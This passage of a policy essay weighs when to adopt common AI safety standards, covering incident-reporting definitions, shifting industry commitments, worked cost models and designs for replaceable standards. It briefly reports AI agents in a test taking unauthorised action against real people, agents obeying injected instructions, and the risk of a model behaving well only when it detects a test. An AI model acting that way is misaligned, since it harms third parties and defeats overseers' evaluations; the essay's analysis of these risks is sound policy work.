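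But reporting laws, unlike response procedures, are meant to help a government learn how often AI agents cause harm and whether the problem is growing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes formal reports as covering "qualifying" incidents, so the definition of an incident determines what the government hears about.

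Suppose a state requires developers to report every control incident, using the federal definition, which leaves out incidents caused by prompt injection. In the first year, agents cause 40 uninstructed incidents and 60 through prompt injection. In the second year, the figures are 20 and 120. Reports would fall from 40 to 20 while total incidents rose from 100 to 140. A legislator who saw only the reports would think that AI agents were becoming safer.

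Cybersecurity laws would cover some of the missing cases, but many apply only to certain industries or kinds of data. If an injected instruction made an agent open a valve or place a large order, its developer might not have to report it. The exclusion also leaves out important evidence about the model, because an agent that obeys any stranger's hidden text is poorly controlled, even though the stranger is to blame for the attack.

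The cause may also be unknown when a report is due. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, which argues that the exclusion is hard to apply because investigators often don't know at first why an agent acted as it did. If the law required a report within three days and the investigation took three weeks, a developer could say in good faith that it suspected an injection and had nothing to report, and a dishonest developer could make the same claim about any incident.

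Outsiders would struggle to check this. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, which would have left the victim six days to save its own evidence. He calls the exclusion a blind spot, and complains that the guidance is addressed to the laboratories although about half of the incidents they had disclosed affected somebody else.

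Both companies sell products for this kind of problem, which is a reason for some caution. The TechRadar article also probably overstates how much the exclusion mattered to recent events. Most of the incidents it lists involved agents exceeding their instructions without an attacker, so the federal definition would cover them. The guidance also tells laboratories to notify outside parties whose systems their agents have compromised. The exclusion would matter more if prompt injection became common, as it might when more businesses let agents read their email and spend money.

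The federal definition could enter California law through SB 53. The signed version lets the state's emergency services office accept federal guidance in place of the state's own reporting duty if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. It isn't clear whether the federal definition is. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, while the federal definition requires no harm. But the federal definition also has an exclusion for prompt injection, which SB 53 lacks. Adopting the federal definition would make California's rule broader in one respect and narrower in another, and a legislator who noticed only the broader coverage could easily regard the change as an improvement.

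NIST could still rewrite the definition easily. It plans to update its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If both parts fed into one system of reports, the gap would largely close. But if ten states had copied the October definition by then, each legislature would have to amend its law. Developers would have to change their reporting systems, and the new rule would make the number of reported incidents jump, so it would be hard to compare one year with the next. These changes would not be ruinously expensive, but they might be enough to delay a correction for years if no single legislature thought the problem urgent.

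### Commitments that changed quickly

So far, though, AI safety norms have changed much faster than the third premise suggests. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic published the policy in 2023, it promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

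Anthropic's pledge lasted less than two and a half years. There is a serious argument for dropping it, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the pledge mattered most under that kind of competition, which made it tempting to continue. Anthropic promised less restraint in the new policy but added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, which fits the earlier suggestion that reporting rules are easier to sustain than capability limits.

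Seven months later, in September, opinion had moved the other way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading laboratories, and coordination between governments. Fladgate reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call, and that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of the month over safety concerns. AI Central reports that OpenAI also reversed its opposition to California's safety bills.

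Governments have changed course nearly as fast. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release, but by the end of September he was praising corporate "self-policing". The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Evaluation norms can also change quickly. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

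These cases show that AI safety norms are not generally hard to change, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen once a common standard had spread. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy without anyone else's agreement, and no other company had built its products around the old one. The EU postponed duties that companies had not yet had to meet, so the change saved them money. It would be harder to raise the requirements in 2030, after thousands of companies had paid to comply with a lower standard. SHA-0 was easy to replace when few products used it, but its successor, SHA-1, took decades to remove.

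### Weak rules that stay and strong rules that don't

Most of the recent changes made somebody's obligations lighter, which suggests a danger rather different from lock-in. A weak rule might be impossible to raise, but a strong rule might not hold. Whether a company keeps a rule depends on what the rule costs it. Let c be the cost of complying, b the benefit of having others accept the company's results, and p the penalty it expects for leaving. If it cares only about these, the company stays when

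b + p ≥ c.

Suppose a company gains b = 5 from staying in, and there is no penalty for leaving. A weak rule that costs it 3 leaves it 2 better off, so it stays. A strong rule that costs it 20 leaves it 15 worse off, so it leaves, even if the strong rule would bring the public an extra safety benefit of 50. Keeping the company in would take an expected penalty of at least 15. The company would also resist replacing the weak rule with the strong one, because the change would make it 17 worse off.

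The third premise is therefore most plausible for a rule that a law refers to and that costs companies little to follow, such as a lenient harmonised standard or the accord's four layers if Congress enacted them. Companies would have little reason to leave such a rule and good reasons to oppose a stricter one. The premise is least plausible for a voluntary promise that is expensive to keep, such as Anthropic's pause pledge. Waiting for better science would not have saved the pledge, because the pressure on it came from competitors.

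The two dangers also need nearly opposite remedies. A standard should be easy to amend if the worry is a weak rule that nobody can strengthen. But a procedure that lets a committee tighten a rule within a month may also let it loosen the rule just as quickly, and the companies that pay for compliance will usually be better organised than the people the rule protects.

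## Standardising early or waiting

The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that keeping a poor standard would do more harm than waiting for a better one. Someone could accept the other three premises and reject this one, because going years without any common standard also does harm.

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify controlling it. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) quotes his conclusion that by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

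The dilemma applies to safety standards too. A government that acts early may entrench a poor rule, but one that waits may find that companies have built products around AI systems it would have preferred to restrict, and that voters have come to depend on them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people could correct later, so how difficult a standard would be to correct deserves as much attention as when to adopt it.

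### A choice over ten years

Suppose a group of states has several candidate standards and cares only about the next ten years. One candidate is right and would bring a benefit of 10 a year, while any of the others would bring 2 a year. The states' best guess today has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and in two years researchers will know which candidate is right.

If the states wait, they get nothing for two years and then 10 a year for eight years, or 80 in total. If they adopt their best guess now and it is right, they get 100. If it is wrong, they get 4 over the first two years and can then switch and get 80 over the other eight. With a switching cost of 10, that comes to 74. Adopting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 74 = 84.4 on average, slightly more than the 80 from waiting.

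| Switching cost | Adopt now, guess right | Adopt now, guess wrong | Adopt now, average | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 100 | 74 | 84.4 | 80 |
| **20** | 100 | 64 | 78.4 | 80 |
| **Switching impossible** | 100 | 20 | 52 | 80 |

The two choices are equally good at a switching cost of about 17. (A cost above 64 has the same effect as making a switch impossible, because the states would do better to put up with the wrong standard for the remaining eight years.)

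There is a simpler way to get the break-even figure. While the states would otherwise be waiting, an early standard brings them an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 a year. In exchange, they take a 60 per cent chance of having to pay the switching cost. If T is the number of years until they know the answer and c is the switching cost, adopting now is better when

5.2 × T > 0.6 × c.

If the answer is two years away, this gives a break-even cost of 17.3. The break-even cost would be about 8.7 if the answer were one year away, and almost 35 if it were four years away. So the longer the answer will take, the stronger the case for acting early instead of waiting.

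The example also shows what option value is. Waiting is worth 80, while a choice that nobody can reverse is worth 52. If the states waited two years and learned nothing, they would face the same irreversible gamble with eight years left, which is worth 41.6, so delay alone loses them 10.4. Learning the answer before they commit raises the value from 41.6 to 80, a gain of 38.4. The option to wait is worth the gain minus the loss, which is 28.

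States can also keep a choice open by adopting a standard they can replace later. States that adopt now and can switch for 10 get 84.4, compared with 52 if they cannot switch, so the option to switch is worth 32.4 to them. People who invoke option value against early AI standards usually mean the value of waiting, but a standard that is easy to replace preserves most of the same freedom and provides some protection in the meantime.

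The switching cost also determines how confident the states need to be. At a cost of 10, they should adopt now if their guess has at least a 23 per cent chance of being right. The threshold rises to 44 per cent at a cost of 20, and to 75 per cent if they could never switch. Immature science is therefore not enough on its own to justify delay. It would be a good reason to put off a standard that is hard to change, such as a capability limit in a treaty that can be amended only by unanimous consent, but not one that is easy to change, such as a reporting form.

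### False assurance, disasters and learning by use

In the example, even the wrong standard does a little good, but a poor safety standard could do harm if developers release models they would otherwise have held back, or if governments relax because every model has passed. Suppose the wrong standard leaves the states worse off by 5 a year. With a switching cost of 10, adopting now is then worth 76, which is less than waiting is worth. Adopting early would be better only if the switching cost were below about 3.3.

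A flawed standard isn't necessarily worse than none. Crash tests with a dummy of an average man probably made cars safer for women too, though less than they might have. The risk of false assurance is greatest when people would have been careful without the standard but stop checking once a system passes. A company that already wanted to release a model might behave no worse with a weak test than with none.

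The example also assumes that researchers will find the answer whether or not anyone adopts a standard. But some faults appear only in use. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI then changed the security of its testing environment. Spending more time designing the test on paper might not have revealed the problem.

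If states can learn which standard is right only by using one, those that wait two years learn nothing in that time. They then have the same 40 per cent chance of choosing correctly, with eight years left. At a switching cost of 10, waiting is worth 64.4, compared with 84.4 for starting now.

Even if research progresses, it may not settle the question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of technological change. If that is the reason, two more years of study could leave researchers with a good understanding of models that are no longer in use. Waiting had its largest advantage when no later correction was possible. Even in that case, if waiting raises the chance of a right choice only from 40 to 60 per cent, it is worth 54.4, barely more than the 52 from choosing immediately.

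A disaster may also happen during the years of waiting. Suppose each of the first two years carries a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the states 200, and that only the right standard would prevent it. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 12, which reduces its value to 68. Adopting now carries 60 per cent of that loss, or 7.2. With a switching cost of 20, adopting now is worth 71.2, so the risk of a disaster reverses the original ranking. But if false assurance from the wrong standard doubled the chance of a disaster, adopting now would be worth 64, less than waiting.

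| Assumption | Adopt now, switching cost 10 | Adopt now, switching cost 20 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 84.4 | 78.4 | 80 |
| **The wrong standard costs 5 a year** | 76 | 70 | 80 |
| **Only use reveals the right standard** | 84.4 | 78.4 | 64.4 or 58.4, depending on the switching cost |
| **Only the right standard prevents a disaster** | 77.2 | 71.2 | 68 |
| **The wrong standard also doubles the chance of that disaster** | 70 | 64 | 68 |

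If the disaster were ten times as bad, it would outweigh everything else in the table, and the choice would depend almost entirely on whether a mediocre standard makes a disaster more or less likely. People who fear an AI catastrophe and agree on how bad it would be can therefore still disagree completely about early standards.

### Trying several standards first

Without a common standard, there has so far been no standard at all, but developers and governments already use a variety of tests and learn something from each.

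Choi (1996), in *Standardization and experimentation*, compares standardising before and after people have tried the competing technologies. An early standard brings the benefits of compatibility immediately, but it may be the wrong one because nobody knows yet how much each technology is worth. Experimenting first gives up some of those early benefits in return for better information.

People already complain about the lack of compatibility between AI safety efforts. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for AISI's tests but again objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* calls the parallel efforts of the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations a "cacophony".

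Separate national tests may still be better than no tests while states wait for a common standard. Suppose that, in the ten-year example, these tests bring the states 3 a year during the wait. Waiting is then worth 86, more than the 84.4 from adopting one standard now at a switching cost of 10. But some states will have built their systems around a test that turns out to be wrong. If half the group has to switch afterwards, at half the total switching cost, waiting is worth only 81. States that had invested in different tests might also fail to converge, which is the splintering that Farrell and Klemperer describe.

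Experimentation has a further problem if nobody is in charge of it. Suppose test A reliably brings a benefit of 6 a year. Test B is new, with a 30 per cent chance of bringing 10 a year and a 70 per cent chance of bringing only 2. A laboratory that needs a test for one year will choose A, because B is worth only 4.4 on average. If a different laboratory makes the choice each year, each will choose A for the same reason, and nobody will find out whether B is better.

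An authority choosing for all ten years would do better to try B first. If one year of use reveals whether B is good, the authority gets 100 when it is and 56 when it is not (2 from the year of B and 54 from nine years of A). The average is 69.2, compared with 60 for using A throughout. The first user of B bears most of the risk and later users get most of the benefit, so a central authority has a reason to experiment that individual laboratories lack.

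Robin Cowan, who also wrote the study of nuclear reactors, models this kind of decision in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991). In his model, a central authority chooses repeatedly among technologies whose merits it doesn't know. He finds that central control can raise the expected value of the whole sequence of choices, but a single technology still comes to dominate, and it isn't necessarily the best one.

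A well-informed authority can still end up with the worse technology, because experiments cost something and their results can mislead. Suppose a good test B has a 20 per cent chance of looking bad in its first year, perhaps because few evaluators know how to use it yet. The chance that B is good but the authority thinks otherwise is then 6 per cent. After one bad year, the chance that B is good has fallen to about 8 per cent, and another trial would cost more than it was worth on average. The authority would be right to return to A, but in some cases it would be permanently abandoning the better test. With increasing returns, A would also improve with use, leaving B further behind.

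Cowan's result weakens the case for waiting in one respect. Deliberate experiment reduces the chance of locking in a poor standard but doesn't remove it, so waiting would avoid only some of the danger of a wrong early choice. The result also suggests that the worst way to wait is to leave each laboratory to choose for itself. NIST's post-quantum contest organised the experiments by giving cryptographers a reason to look for weaknesses in methods that nobody yet relied on.

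### Where the real proposals fall

Few people argue unconditionally for standardising now or for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the dangers of both as an "evidence dilemma", but does not settle which is greater. The main proposals differ in what they would standardise early and in what their proponents expect to happen during any delay.

Cihon recommended in 2019 that the AI community engage with international standards bodies "sooner rather than later". He noted that two leading bodies were already working on AI, ISO mostly on market efficiency and IEEE mostly on ethics, while the leading AI laboratories that worried about safety were absent. He also expected standard-setting to become more contentious over time, as it had in telecommunications. On this view, the states in the ten-year example are wrong to think they can wait and then choose freely, because somebody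 else will choose in the meantime. OpenAI's request in September 2026 for an American-led global standard also favours moving early.

Cihon also suggested that good standards could move research money away from opaque and unsafe methods. The same effect would make a wrong standard more harmful, because it would draw money away from whatever turned out to be right. His argument is therefore stronger for standards that require a result, such as a system that fails safely, than for ones that prescribe a technique.

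In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued for building the capacity to set standards before the safety techniques exist. They expected a suitable organisation to take several years to create, and expected governments to overlook good practices otherwise when writing laws. They wanted the organisation to be able to update its standards very quickly. They also listed disadvantages of relying on standards bodies, including industry capture and a built-in preference for uniformity over experimentation.

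States can set up a committee early and still wait to choose the standard. In the ten-year example, suppose the states know the right standard after two years but need another two to set up a committee and write the standard down. Waiting is then worth 60 instead of 80. Setting up the committee in advance would avoid that loss of 20 without committing the states to any candidate. The risk is that a committee with staff and a budget will feel obliged to publish something even if the research isn't ready.

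In a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon noted that standards usually spread good practice from the leading organisations to everyone else, but can't easily influence the leaders. If the greatest dangers come from the most advanced models, an early standard might mostly improve the behaviour of less dangerous developers.

AISI wants to develop the practices first. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. Its recent work shows how much there is still to learn. In 2026 it found that raising the usual cap on the computing power an agent may use in a test changes the agent's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be improving. If states had agreed on a common test a year earlier, they would probably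 have included a cap, and their scores would have understated what the agents could do.

Best practice can become common without a treaty. AISI (2026) reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice by the time it met in Seoul in July. The network has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and the UK, but not China. Such guidance is like a standard adopted early that is still easy to replace, as long as laws and contracts don't refer to it.

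On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something smaller, a pilot in which a few willing countries and organisations would share reports of AI incidents. They would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes his advice to begin with "a practical and flexible approach" instead of an elaborate international architecture.

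A pilot is most useful when states can learn whether a standard works only by using it. Suppose a tenth of the states try the standard for two years, get a tenth of the usual benefits, and bear a tenth of the switching cost if they have to switch. The rest wait, and all the states learn from the trial. With a total switching cost of 20, the pilot is worth 79.8, slightly more than the 78.4 from adopting the standard everywhere. If switching were impossible, full adoption would be worth only 52, but the pilot would still be worth 77.2 because at most a tenth of the states would be stuck with a mistake. With a switching cost of 10, the states would do better to adopt the standard everywhere at once.

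These figures leave out network effects, which would make a small trial less rewarding for its members. Members of a small reporting scheme may also learn slowly. If there were 40 serious incidents a year worldwide and the pilot covered a tenth of them, its members would have only four a year to study. Wong's proposal partly deals with this by including near misses, as aviation does, since they are far more common than accidents.

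The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing now without deciding whether to act. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI. In reply, the institute's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations that it calls low-regret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues, explains that each one should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives. None should create a regulator that a few companies could turn to their own advantage.

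Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have. With a switching cost of 20 in the ten-year example, states that adopt now and guess wrong end up with 64 when they could have had 80, a regret of 16. States that wait may find that their first guess was right, and then their regret is 20. So waiting has the better average result but the larger possible regret. A low-regret measure avoids both kinds of loss. Better technology for verifying compliance with an agreement would probably qualify, because it would be useful whichever limits states eventually chose.

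The institute's proposals also show that keeping an option open can take work. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its disadvantages, but they say their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without preparation. A government that does nothing for two years may then be unable to measure the danger or check whether anyone is complying, in which case it would have accepted the drawbacks of delay without gaining the freedom to choose.

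Some of the 23 measures are harder to reverse than the label suggests. The institute wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting and on how companies manage the risks of automated research. One bill it describes, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A reporting duty is a small burden, but a statute that defined "incident" badly could be hard to correct. The institute judges measures by whether they would be worth having if the danger proved unlikely. It should also consider what would happen if the danger were real and a measure addressed the wrong part of it.

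Another objection to early rules is that they entrench the companies that helped write them. The chairman of the FTC and critics of the White House accord have both raised versions of this concern. If the companies that benefited from the wrong standard in the ten-year example could raise the switching cost from 10 to 30, adopting now would be worth 72.4, and the states would do better to wait.

But delay may help the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already planning their own standards body, where smaller developers would have less influence than in a public process. A later public standard might then copy the companies' rules. So the objection is a good reason to care who writes an early standard and who can amend it, but it doesn't clearly favour waiting.

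### Why a later standard might be no better

The case for waiting depends on states using what they learn in the meantime, and Florian Rabitz's theory of how countries regulate technology suggests that they often won't.

According to Rabitz, two things make early agreement difficult. Governments are uncertain about what a new technology will do, so they disagree about what they would gain from controlling it. The technology is also concentrated in a few countries, which get most of its benefits and would like others to keep bearing some of its costs. Early international rules are therefore shallow, and are usually declarations, guidelines and recommendations.

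Both obstacles shrink as researchers learn more and the technology spreads. By then, however, companies, public agencies and existing rules have adapted to the technology and to one another. Governments are less able to depart from these arrangements and have less reason to, so they tend to make the existing rules binding without changing much of what those rules require. Rabitz concludes that international regulation of technology tends to be inefficient whether it comes early or late.

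His main example is nuclear safety. In 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary safety standards. Within a year or so of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of an accident and the other on helping afterwards. These largely turned existing voluntary practice into law, and neither was about preventing accidents. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety also made existing technical provisions binding, but its rules on closing unsafe reactors were vague and its system for reviewing compliance was weak. Some of the complaints about notification made after Chernobyl still applied after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

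Synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things, is his example of an early technology. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and countries have discussed synthetic biology under the treaties on biological weapons and biodiversity but have agreed on very few binding rules. The example fits the first half of the theory, but it can't yet test the second half because nobody knows what the later rules will look like.

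The nuclear evidence suggests lock-in but has other explanations. A government that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its power stations would have resisted strong rules in 1955 as well as in 1994. Rabitz himself cites the view that the treaties are weak because they followed the nuclear industry's preferences. To show that lock-in made them weak, he needs to know what states would have agreed to without it, and he can only infer this from experts' opinions about which rules would work better.

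Some later agreements have gone well beyond earlier ones. Cihon mentions the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer that did not require cuts in any particular chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. The tanker standards that came into force in 1983 also replaced decades of weaker rules with requirements for new equipment. Rabitz allows for such exceptions and says the tendency will be stronger for some technologies than for others.

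Early agreement on AI safety is difficult because a few companies in a few countries build the leading models and experts disagree about the danger. These obstacles may not shrink with time. They shrank for nuclear power as it spread from a handful of countries in the 1950s to 32 by 2024 and engineers came to understand its risks fairly well. But each generation of AI models may bring new abilities and new uncertainty, and the most advanced models may cost so much that only a few companies and countries can build them. If so, governments could wait a long time for conditions that favour a strong agreement.

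Rabitz's theory can be added to the ten-year example. Suppose researchers identify the right standard after two years, but governments adopt it only half the time and otherwise give legal force to a poor one worth 2 a year. Waiting is then worth 48 instead of 80. Because of the same inertia, states that adopted the wrong standard early would switch only half the time. If switching reduces the total value by 10, adopting now would be worth 68.2.

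That comparison overstates the value of acting early because it assumes that governments could agree on a strong standard at the start. If even the right kind of early standard were so weak that it brought only 5 a year, and governments never strengthened it, adopting now would be worth about 48, the same as waiting.

If Rabitz is right, neither standardising early nor waiting looks good, and the content of early voluntary rules matters more than their legal status suggests. The categories that countries choose for a small reporting pilot could reappear years later in a treaty, when they would be much harder to change. Singapore's pilot would need such categories almost immediately, and its members could easily borrow the American agencies' definition of a control incident, which excludes prompt injection.

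## How to build a standard that can be replaced

In the ten-year example, adopting a standard early was worthwhile if replacing it later would cost less than about 17. The people who write a standard partly control that cost, because they decide how much it specifies and who must agree to change it.

### Fixing less in the text

A test is easier to replace if the standard doesn't name it. A common standard could specify only how developers present their evidence. Drug regulators work this way. Since 2003, companies seeking to sell a new medicine in the EU or Japan have had to use a format called the Common Technical Document, which the American regulator also accepts. The format has set places for manufacturing data, animal studies and clinical trials, but it doesn't determine which studies a company must do, so a regulator can ask for a new kind of trial without renegotiating the format.

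An AI version might require every developer to report which danger it tested for, which test and version it used, how much computing power the model could use, and the score. But two reports can look alike even if their results aren't comparable, since one developer might have used 1,000 hard questions and another 20 easy ones. Much of the benefit of everyone using the same test comes from comparing results, so this design gives up some of the reason for having a standard.

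A performance requirement goes further and fixes the result a developer must achieve, but not the technique. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of air pollution, where regulators can limit emissions and let each firm decide how to meet the limit. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this suits AI, because its risks are too varied for simple measures. They also expect small firms to struggle without concrete guidance on how to comply.

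A standard that specifies a result still needs a test, and a firm may design its product to pass the test without achieving the result. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and reduced pollution only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test would cause the same problem. After the scandal, the EU kept its emissions limit and began to require road tests as well. The EU could therefore improve its testing without debating again how clean a car should be, although at first it let cars emit about twice the limit on the road.

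### Leaving the choice to adopters

Mueller and Yoo would mostly keep AI standards out of the law. They favour voluntary standards from private bodies that are open to companies, researchers and civil society. Several standards could then compete, and developers and users could abandon those that worked badly. Wi-Fi, for example, became the usual way of connecting devices to a local network because it was faster than Bluetooth and had a longer range, although many people had once expected Bluetooth to win.

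Mueller and Yoo's main evidence against putting technical details in statutes is the use of computing power to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 calculations in training, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used 10^26. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power. Both measures allowed the threshold to be updated, but Mueller and Yoo point out that this involved formal procedures, which take time.

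Mueller and Yoo also warn private bodies against standardising too soon. In the 1980s many governments backed Open Systems Interconnection, a set of network standards that a committee planned before anyone had built most of it, and it turned out to be too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force asked for working software before it approved a standard, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo fear that untested AI safety standards would likewise fail to spread, or would spread and give only an illusion of safety.

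Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, adds that different industries will probably need different standards. He would have each standard cover performance, training data, validation methods, protection against attacks and acceptable risk. He also wants evaluators to keep checking systems after release, because some behaviour appears only when many people use them. One standard he treats as a model is a 2022 standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. It covers seven common driving situations and lists 23 attributes that inspectors can verify, plus six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A committee could revise one of these parts without changing the rest.

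These proposals would make it much easier to leave a poor standard, but also easier to leave a good one. Mueller and Yoo concede that firms may ignore a standard that costs them money and brings no immediate benefit, and they rely partly on the threat of regulation to prevent this. Competition between standards worked for Wi-Fi because the people who chose a standard suffered if it was slow. A developer choosing a safety test doesn't bear most of the harm from an accident, so it may prefer the test that is easiest to pass. Dividing standards by industry also doesn't help with a danger like the pathogen one, which comes from a general-purpose model and isn't specific to any industry.

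### Making the test easy to swap

Cryptographers learned from cases like SHA-1 to plan for replacement. Cryptographic agility means building a system so that its operators can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the rest. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the methods it supports and the site picks one. A new method can therefore spread one machine at a time, while machines that lack it keep working.

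Replaceable standards typically fail because old methods stay on the list of accepted ones. In 2015 researchers described Logjam, an attack in which somebody intercepting a connection could trick both sides into using deliberately weak encryption left over from American export rules of the 1990s. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. An AI law could similarly refer to a list of accepted tests, and developers could build their systems to run any of them. Unless somebody removed the old tests, developers could keep choosing the weakest.

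Running the old and new tests in parallel, with a table for converting scores, would also make replacement easier. In the game of one hundred states, the table would preserve some of the network gain for a state that switched to test B by itself. With no switching cost, the results are:

| Share of the network gain that conversion preserves | Payoff to a state that switches to B alone (110 if it stays) | States needed before B is attractive |
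|---|---|---|
| **None** | 31 | 41 |
| **50 per cent** | 80.5 | 31 |
| **70 per cent** | 100.3 | 18 |
| **80 per cent** | 110.2 | 1 |

If conversion preserves at least about 80 per cent of the gain, a state can leave the standard on its own and the lock-in disappears. With a switching cost of 15, conversion must preserve about 95 per cent, which is probably too much to expect when the two tests measure different things.

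The EU converted scores when it introduced a new laboratory test for cars in 2017. Its carbon dioxide targets still referred to the old test, so the European Commission supplied software that estimated the old result from the new measurements. This kept the targets usable, but later targets would require percentage cuts from a starting point on the new test. In 2018 the Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring inflated results to raise that starting point and make the cuts easier. AI developers could similarly make their models perform unusually well or badly while evaluators worked out the conversion.

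### Amending a rule without every signature

Standards bodies often set a date for reviewing or ending a standard. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2007 to review two small allowances for ozone-depleting chemicals, one in 2015 and one in 2025. A review date puts the standard on the agenda even if nobody has an interest in raising it, but the members can hold the review and change nothing.

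An expiry date is harder to ignore but riskier. The US government's security standards for high-risk chemical plants expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress had not renewed them, and inspectors lost the power to enforce them. A safer design for AI would keep the duty to test after the expiry date, but passing the old test would no longer count under the law. Developers would then have a reason to want the replacement ready on time.

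Treaties are especially hard to amend, as the IMO's guide to its treaties, *Conventions*, explains. Amendments to the agency's early conventions usually took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had accepted them. States adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

The 1974 convention replaced this procedure with tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of its technical annexes takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Suppose a treaty has 100 members, of which 55 accept an amendment, 10 with small fleets object and 35 never reply. Under the old procedure the amendment fails, because it needs 67 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because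 blocking it would take 34 objections. IMO amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months.

But a government that stays silent may not have read the amendment or prepared to enforce it. The IMO cannot enforce its conventions, so a rule can enter into force everywhere and still have little effect in some countries.

The Montreal Protocol has an even stronger procedure, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*. After a scientific assessment, the parties can adjust the controls on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must have six months' notice of a proposal and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive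 formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol both adjusted and amended it. The adjustments, which changed a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals, needed ratification and did not take effect until August 1992. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, the parties have made adjustments at seven meetings, most recently in 2018.

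National courts might not treat decisions made without ratification as law. In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule allowing some continued use of the pesticide methyl bromide, and an environmental group sued because it thought the rule allowed more than the Montreal parties had permitted. JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds EPA pesticide rule despite treaty* (2006) reports that the court did not consider the agency bound by "postratification side agreements". Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) explains that the judges also thought giving an international body's decisions the force of federal law would raise serious constitutional problems. The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments, which US ozone law expressly includes in its definition of the Protocol. A treaty on AI testing would probably need similar wording in each country's law.

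### Why invest in a temporary standard?

The main objection to all these designs is that a standard people expect to change may never become common. Suppose a developer must spend 30 on training staff and building equipment to adopt a testing standard, which then brings a benefit of 10 a year. If the standard lasts five years, the developer gains 20. If a new version makes the investment worthless after two years, the developer loses 10, and it would lose another 10 on each later version. It would do better not to adopt the standard, and if enough developers reasoned this way, the standard would never reach its tipping point.

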